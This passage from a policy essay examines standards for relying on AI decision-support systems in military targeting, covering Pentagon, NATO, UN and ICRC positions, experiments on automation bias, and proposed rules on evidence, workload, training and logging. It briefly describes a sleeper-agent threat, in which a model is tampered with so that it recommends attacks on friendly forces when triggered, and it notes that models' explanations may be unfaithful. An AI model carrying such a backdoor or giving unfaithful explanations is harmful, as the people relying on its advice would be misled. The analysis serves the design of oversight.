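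To fill the gap, Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. They want the chain of command to name one person accountable for each engagement in which AI helped find the target or recommended force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would have to keep logs and readable records of the software's reasoning, and lawyers would have to review each system as a means or method of warfare.

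Naming an accountable person is the most useful of these proposals, since at Minab nobody seems to have had the job of confirming the building's use. The duty to review carefully is weaker, because "carefully" is no more definite than "appropriate".

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI. In it, he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that companies could not forbid uses that the law allows. The strategy binds the department's staff, and a company becomes bound by the "any lawful use" term when it signs a contract that includes it.

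If this policy's only limit on using a chatbot in targeting is that the use must be lawful, the limits on relying on it come from the duty to verify, the presumption in cases of doubt, the rule on proportionality and any rules the Pentagon writes for itself. A supplier that knows its model is unreliable at some task can warn the customer but cannot use the contract to prohibit using the model for it.

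Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon was using, would not accept this without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

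Both sides had a reasonable concern. A company may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a contractual limit applies even if no officer notices the failure. But a commander cannot easily plan an operation that a supplier can veto. A company's limits are also not set democratically, and they can change when its management or commercial interests do. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

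The outcome of the dispute has limited bearing on decision support, because neither of Anthropic's exceptions covered software that recommends a target to a person who then approves it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in the same week, and its limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit can be no stricter than the policy behind it, so if the policy does not regulate how an analyst relies on a recommendation, the contract does not either.

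### British and NATO policy

Britain's JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to decision support. One of its principles is that the relevant people must appropriately understand a system's outputs. This addresses reliance more directly than Directive 3000.09 does, because it concerns the person who reads the advice as well as the design of a weapon. The principle resembles the fourth condition of the FDA's test for medical software, but the FDA gives examples of what a doctor must be able to see, whereas "appropriately understood" leaves each project to decide what its users need.

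Its enforcement is mostly internal. Project teams assess a system's ethical risks, and a named senior officer is responsible for ensuring that they do. This arrangement gives someone a reason to ask questions before the system enters service, but it is less suited to finding out whether analysts still check the system's output a year later, when no approval is pending.

NATO's principles include reliability, traceability and human responsibility. They apply to decision support too, but each ally puts them into practice in its own way. Both NATO's principles and the American principles of 2020 use the words "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but allies may still check AI output to different standards. When one ally's analyst passes a target to another ally's pilot, the pilot's commander may be unable to tell whether the analyst looked at the image.

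### The Political Declaration and the United Nations

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy explicitly addresses automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote a clause that urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments that fit the context. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, though China and Russia had not.

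The training clause sensibly covers those who approve the use of AI, because commanders may rely on software they never use themselves. But training is a limited remedy, since knowledge of AI did not predict which West Point cadets followed wrong advice. A state could satisfy the clause with a one-hour course, without testing whether its staff had become better at rejecting wrong advice.

States have also discussed automation bias in UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A draft from May 2025, also quoted by Kahn and colleagues, would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes further than training, since an armed force would have to measure errors to detect them.

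JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and those opposed included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which held that existing law already covers the technology. Members instead gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the agreement watered down, but the Swiss ambassador who presided defended it as a significant step forward. According to JURIST, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

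The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. But even a binding treaty might do little to regulate decision support, and it could make rules on reliance more necessary. If it banned weapons that attack people by themselves, a state could add an approval button to such a weapon and call the result decision support.

The UN General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly in a separate process. Its resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked states for their views. The UN Secretary-General summarised the replies in a June 2025 report, without prejudice to any state's position. The resolution does not bind states, and it sets no test that an officer or inspector could apply.

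### The Red Cross position on decision support

The ICRC's submission contains the most detailed international recommendations on the subject. Its central principle is that decision-support systems must support human judgment and never replace it. The ICRC does not oppose these systems and accepts that AI could help commanders comply with the law, for instance by gathering public information about where civilians are or by tracking their movements and alerting troops.

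Several of its recommendations would have been relevant at Minab. Screens should show how current the underlying data are and let users challenge an output. Developers should test systems with realistic civilian activity and study how people use them, including whether users rely on them too much. They should retest a system whenever a change affects what it does, and tell users about the limits of the tests, such as whether the system has been tried only in simulations. Armed forces should use a system only for tasks and settings in which it has been specifically tested, and should first ask whether they need it at all.

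The ICRC also wants lawyers to review decision-support systems before use. Article 36 of the protocol requires its members to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that software that recommends targets, though not obviously a weapon, can be part of a method of warfare if it affects how forces use weapons. On this reading, a review should consider how people tend to use the software as well as what it does, and a change that alters its effects requires a new review. Dozens of updates, such as those to Maven after Minab, could therefore require many new reviews. The United States is not bound by Article 36, and the proposal from Rosen and Anderson-Samways to make such reviews mandatory implies that they are not routine.

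The organisation cannot make law, and it presents these recommendations as preliminary. It also goes beyond the evidence when it states that automation bias is particularly pronounced under pressure, because the experiments with time limits gave mixed results. The recommendations on testing and data do not depend on that claim.

On November 24, 2026, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Her wording is broader than a ban on certain weapons and could include decision support. She did not specify how much a person must know and do to be in control.

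### Statements by the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this.

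An agreement would be valuable if it reduced the danger that either country's software could start or escalate a fight without anyone deciding to. It would be a very weak rule on reliance, because it would require a person to be involved but not to check the software's output, and neither government could easily verify what happens inside the other's headquarters.

### Congress

Congress provided for a Pentagon team to assess AI models and develop a standard framework for doing so in section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing now, since commanders are using the systems before the framework exists. A common framework could give users better evidence of how far to trust a model if it tests the model on military tasks and the results reach the analysts.

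Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026 after the dispute with Anthropic, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

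Unlike a Pentagon directive, a statute would bind future defence secretaries, and courts and inspectors general could refer to it. But the bill's rule on lethal force is about whether a person authorises an attack, so it would not change a commander's duties to check the AI recommendations he approves.

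## What a separate military standard would contain, and the arguments over it

Some people who want clearer rules on what an analyst must check before accepting an AI recommendation think armed forces need rules of their own. Others think armed forces and civilians should share general rules, and still others want the rules to depend on the task.

### Separate, general or task-based rules

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to write rules specifically for military decision support, and Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to consider decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. The best argument for separate rules is that armed forces have enemies who will attack their software. An enemy might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but recommends attacks on friendly forces when it meets a particular trigger. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, research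 suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures. When users cannot check the advice themselves, civilian rules often rely on testing, as the FDA's rules on medical software do. If sabotage can survive that testing, a good result gives an army less assurance than it gives a hospital.

Banks and power companies also face saboteurs, though, so a general rule could require any organisation to test its software against likely attacks. Several of Rosen and Anderson-Samways's other proposals, such as naming an accountable person, keeping logs and training users, would suit a hospital just as well.

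A general standard would apply the same rule everywhere, with the amount of checking depending on the facts of each case. *Trust but Verify*, by US Air Force officer Perry (2026), comes close to this in practice. It starts from a public benchmark for language models and gives more weight to the qualities that matter most in war. Shared rules would let armed forces draw on the much larger body of civilian research, and would make it harder for them to use secrecy or urgency to justify lower standards.

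But a rule to check advice in proportion to the likely harm works only if someone can estimate how often the advice is wrong. CSIS's *Help Wanted* argues that uncertainty about errors may be acceptable in software that recommends films, but that in war it could lead to misguided attacks. Errors are also harder to measure in war, because an army may never learn whom it killed, while a streaming company quickly learns whether viewers liked a film.

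In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College argues that the standard should depend on the task. Pfaff accepts that reliability is a good test for software that classifies vehicles or summarises information, because someone can in principle check the output. It is a poor test for software that drafts plans or predicts what an enemy intends, because the best available plan may still fail and a worse one may succeed by coincidence. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* makes the related point that machines may be able to replace human decisions where problems are well defined and data are plentiful, conditions that are rare in war. On this view, the rules should differ more between a fuel summary and a strike recommendation from the same headquarters than between a headquarters and a hospital.

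Tasks are hard to separate because a sentence in a summary can become the evidence for a strike. Pfaff also gives commanders no clear limit on mistakes. He would judge planning software by whether the people and machines together suit their environment well enough to learn and adapt, and he compares them with predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive. But unlike a predator's missed catch, a mistaken strike kills somebody else, so armed forces need a limit on errors as well as the ability to learn from them.

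### Do strict rules cost lives?

Plummer (2025) warns in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that if American troops do not trust their AI systems enough to use them, enemies who accept more risk will seize the initiative. Strict rules could increase this distrust by teaching staff that the software is dangerous. If staff then reject a correct warning or miss a launcher, people may die.

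Distrusting an AI can lead to worse decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. If the experiment's four groups were the same size, the published figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time. Participants relied on it appropriately in about 64% of trials, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

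The same figures imply that participants accepted wrong advice in about 15% of trials. If both mistakes are equally bad, rejecting right advice did more harm overall than accepting wrong advice. But if accepting wrong advice is even twice as bad as rejecting right advice, it did more harm overall. The objection is therefore strong for threat warnings and weak for strikes on fixed buildings.

A rule doesn't have to increase distrust, either. When an officer has to compare a record with a new image, a match gives the officer a reason to act. In *Black Box Warfare*, just three extra pieces of source data per strike closed the gap between human and AI recommendations, according to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security.

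### Comparing software with human analysts

Human analysts make mistakes too, so demanding perfection from software would be unreasonable. Perry points out that officers often act on instinct and explain themselves afterwards, and asks why machines should have to be more transparent than people. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, likewise warn against setting an "impossibly high" bar, since commanders have always trusted fallible people. AI also does well on some tests designed for officers. In a mock oral examination in strategy held by the US Army War College in February 2026, an AI earned an A-minus in all three categories, according to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*.

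It is fair to compare AI with people, but an exam grade is the wrong evidence. Examiners can judge an answer about strategy as they hear it, but the grade does not measure how often software mistakes a clinic for a barracks. To measure that, an army would have to give the same cases, with known answers, to analysts alone, to the software alone, and to analysts using the software. The third test is necessary because analysts using the software can do worse than the software alone, as apparently happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

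If the software does better in such a comparison, that is a good reason to rely on it more for that task. Besides comparing average performance, testers should look for mistakes that would recur across a whole campaign, because one model may misread the same kind of roof in every town, whereas ten analysts will seldom all misread it.

### Weighted scores, trust points and operators' judgment

Perry offers the most detailed scoring system. He groups 22 measures of a language model under character, competence and control, and weights each by its importance to military decisions. Factual knowledge and accuracy on misleading questions get the highest weight, 1.5. Resistance to inventing facts gets 1.4, and resistance to flattering the user gets 1.1. Privacy gets only 0.8 because military networks are already secure.

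These weights would not work well for setting a pass mark. Perry describes factual accuracy as non-negotiable, but in a weighted average, high scores on other measures can offset almost any weakness. Across the 20 of his measures that have benchmarks, a model that scored zero for resistance to inventing facts would lose less than 6% of the total, and the measures of character would together count for more than those of competence. A standard based on his priorities should instead set a minimum score for each essential quality.

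Perry compared the models' rankings rather than their average scores, because the benchmark's measures use different scales. He found the models from OpenAI and Meta the strongest. His data came from a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the ranking is little help in choosing a model now. He had no scores for transparency and accountability, the two measures of control, and recommends that people judge these for themselves until researchers develop proper tests.

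Balis and O'Neill avoid the problem with averages by multiplying trust across five "trust points": the system's purpose, its data, how it processes that data, its outputs and the organisation around it. Zero trust in one therefore means zero trust overall. This suits a case like Minab, where good software could not make up for a bad record. But they give no scale for measuring any of the five. If each were a probability of 90%, the product would be 59%, and it is unclear whether a commander should consider that enough.

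Plummer would let the people who use a system decide whether it is trustworthy. He wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production or service, and he wants the Pentagon's chief AI officer to settle conflicts between operators, engineers and lawyers. He would test whether the system works with poor communications, reduces mental effort, integrates with other command-post software and fails gracefully. A Royal Australian Air Force teaching note takes a similar view.

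Operators are the best judges of whether a tool is usable, and a system that passes every laboratory test is worthless if it overheats in the field. But none of Plummer's questions is directly about how often the advice is right. Staff who never learn the outcome of a strike can judge that no better than the students who received no feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

A story from Balis and O'Neill suggests that operators' trust is a good standard when the operators bear the consequences of failure. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, paratroopers lost confidence. The army restored their confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed. The supervisor had every reason to be careful, and a failure would have been obvious. Aircrew who rely on software for threat warnings are in a similar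 position, because they bear the consequences if it is wrong. A targeting officer who approves a strike on a building does not face that risk, so her confidence in the software is much weaker evidence that it is safe for the people who live there.

### What training and design can change

A study can show that training taught people about AI without showing that they use it better. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared 141 people who did a role-play about how a language model learns with 133 who did a different activity. The role-play group scored higher on AI literacy afterwards (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 in the role-play group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the other, perhaps because both activities covered AI's limitations. Neither score measures whether people reject wrong advice and keep following right advice.

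The evidence on officers is weaker still. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point study, told Defense One that its results suggest training against automation bias could be effective, but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military. Cadets were not randomly assigned to the training, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it caused their better results.

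Knowledge of the task helps somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors and members of the public saw an AI's label for each case without an explanation. When the label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%.

Armed forces could copy the study design in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk et al., 2026). All participants watched a video about chatbots' tendency to agree with users, and some then learned five ways of prompting a chatbot more critically. The researchers compared participants' rankings in a survival exercise with experts' rankings, before and after the training. They also scored the chatbot's advice separately, which helps distinguish participants who judged the advice better from those who simply got better advice.

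Explanations seem to encourage people to follow an AI's advice more than they help people spot its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* varied whether people saw only the AI's overall advice or also saw an explanation, separate advice for each type of data, or both.

| What participants saw | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and advice for each type of data | 63.1% |
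| Overall advice and an explanation | 63.9% |
| All three | 66.9% |

The improvement came from people following right advice more often. The researchers detected no increase in how often people overrode wrong advice. In targeting, explanations might therefore reduce missed targets without preventing mistaken strikes. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations prevented blind acceptance only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A link to the original image meets that condition better than a paragraph about why the model is confident. Even good explanations may not be enough for strategic advice. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the harder it is for people to understand.

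Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice has better support. In Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, people under time pressure accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes when they answered first, though they also worked more slowly. The cadets at West Point all answered before seeing any advice, so that study cannot show whether the order helped.

Decision-makers are often advised to consider alternatives, but a general reminder to think critically resembles the warning that students ignored in Jones and colleagues' experiments. A specific question is more promising. An analyst who must write down what would show that a building is a school has something to look for, such as a playground or a separate entrance. Armed forces should test such questions with planted mistakes before making them compulsory, because people can learn to fill in a form without checking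 the evidence.

### Possible rules and how they could fail

A standard could require evidence of the system's error rate on the task and in the conditions where staff will use it, instead of assurances such as "extensively tested". Balis and O'Neill cite a news report about an Air Force targeting system that estimated its own success rate at 90% when the real figure was closer to 25%. ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), from a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, recommends assessing performance in the operational setting and treating the user as part of the system.

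Staff also need a figure they can understand. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a benchmark score of 85% may mean little to an ordinary user. "It identified 184 of 200 buildings correctly in this region" is clearer, though a sample of that size is consistent with a true rate of about 87% to 95%. Testers could inflate the figure by choosing easy buildings. A high figure can also encourage overreliance, even when it is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

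A rule on the age and source of data would require the approval screen to show the date of the newest evidence. The main support for the rule is past mistakes such as Minab, since no experiment has shown how many wrong strikes it would prevent. Someone could evade it by re-saving an old record so that it appears new. It would also fail if most records carried warnings, because staff would get used to dismissing them. The platform could therefore stop a file from advancing until a named person had obtained newer evidence or explained why that was impossible.

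For strikes that could kill many civilians, a standard could require a second source independent of the one behind the recommendation. The EU's two-person rule for face recognition is a civilian precedent, though it requires a second reviewer, not more evidence. As the earlier satellite image example showed, one independent source can make a mistake much less likely. The rule's effectiveness would depend on how armed forces set its threshold. If it applied only when a strike was likely to kill more than five civilians, planners could divide an attack expected to kill 12 into three attacks expected to kill four each. The rule would also fail if the casualty estimate came from the same bad record used to identify the target. Requiring a second source for every building targeted in a populated area would be safer.

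A standard could limit workload by setting a minimum review time or a maximum number of approvals per shift. Under either limit, a commander who wanted more strikes would have to find more reviewers. The argument for these limits is mainly arithmetic, since the experiments on time pressure gave mixed results. Reviewers could easily evade a minimum time by leaving a file open. A maximum of 24 files in a 12-hour shift would allow an average of 30 minutes per file, and a reviewer could still spend five minutes on an easy one and two hours on a hard one. Commanders could evade this limit by putting 40 targets into one file, so it should apply to the number of places that weapons will hit.

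Certified training would require staff to qualify on each system. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* recommends simulations in which commanders learn to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, along with procedures that encourage critical use. A certificate should depend on catching planted mistakes, not on attendance, and the test should contain enough of them that weak analysts rarely pass by luck. If the pass mark is 80% of the planted mistakes, an analyst who normally catches 60% has about a 17% chance of passing a test with ten of them, but less than a 1% chance with 50. The test must also include plenty of correct recommendations, or analysts could pass by rejecting everything. Some analysts will be more alert in a test than at work, so units should also plant mistakes in ordinary exercises without warning.

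Logging makes the other rules enforceable, because an inspector can check whether people followed them. Perry compares such records with an aircraft's flight recorder and proposes a score for how well investigators can trace a recommendation back to its inputs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the model's written reasoning. That may help, but Perry notes that models' explanations sometimes do not reflect how they reached an answer, so the reasoning cannot replace a record of what the officer saw and did. The main weakness of a log is that it cannot help prevent a disaster if it is only read afterward.

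Finally, a standard could require that a system be suspended after it contributes to serious harm. Balis and O'Neill suggest a duty of "continuing trustworthiness", like the duty to keep showing that an aircraft is airworthy after it enters service. Suspension would stop a known fault from causing more deaths and would give the supplier and the command a reason to find the cause quickly, but it would also give them a reason not to report the harm. A credible report should be enough to trigger suspension, because an official finding might not come until after the war had ended.

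Suspending a whole platform during a battle could leave troops without warnings of attack, so armed forces should be able to switch off one function and keep others running. After Minab, for instance, a commander could have stopped staff from using existing building records to approve strikes while still sending threat warnings to pilots.

### A strike recommendation and a staff summary

The same checklist could apply to AI used for targeting and for logistics. For example, it could cover both software that recommends striking a building that its records list as an army workshop and a chatbot that summarises 60 reports on fuel and roads so that an officer can plan supply convoys.

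| Rule | Strike on the workshop | Summary for convoys |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 184 of 200 similar buildings identified correctly | Regular spot checks of past summaries |
| Age and source | Newest evidence is three years old, so get a new image | Show the date of each report |
| Independent source | Required | Only for figures that would change the plan |
| Workload | At most 24 targets per shift | No limit |
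| Training | Test with planted mistakes | Short course on common errors |
| Log | Evidence, screen, actions and reason for approval | Original reports and final summary |
| Suspension | After a credible report of serious civilian harm | After a serious supply failure |

Suppose that, in the strike case, killing civilians by mistake would be 50 times as bad as leaving a real workshop standing. The threshold for acting is then 98%, so the system's 92% is not enough, and the officer obtains a new image. If such images contradict 80% of wrong records and 5% of right ones, an image that matches the record raises the probability to 98.2%, barely above the threshold. But the test result is also consistent with a true accuracy of 87%, and a match would then raise the probability to only 97%, below the threshold.

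The workshop will still be there tomorrow, so she asks for a day of drone surveillance. If the surveillance is as reliable as the image and independent of it, a second match would raise even the lower figure to about 99.3%. If the drone shows children arriving in the morning, she stops the strike. If both checks support the record, the commander still has to consider who lives nearby and whether destroying the workshop is worth the danger to them.

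The summary needs much less work. The officer opens the reports behind the three or four figures that determine where the convoys go, and accepts the other figures unchecked. If the chatbot has written 40,000 litres instead of 4,000 for one unit, that unit will probably complain before it runs out of fuel. Checking all 60 reports would use up most of the time the chatbot saved.

But suppose the summary also mentions that a school beside one of the roads has closed. This hardly matters to the convoy, but if a targeting officer later copies the sentence into a strike file, it becomes evidence that the building is empty. She should then have to find the original report, check its date and confirm the closure from another source, as she would for any other claim about a target. To make that possible, the platform would have to mark AI-written sentences and keep the mark, with a link to the source,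 wherever people copy them.
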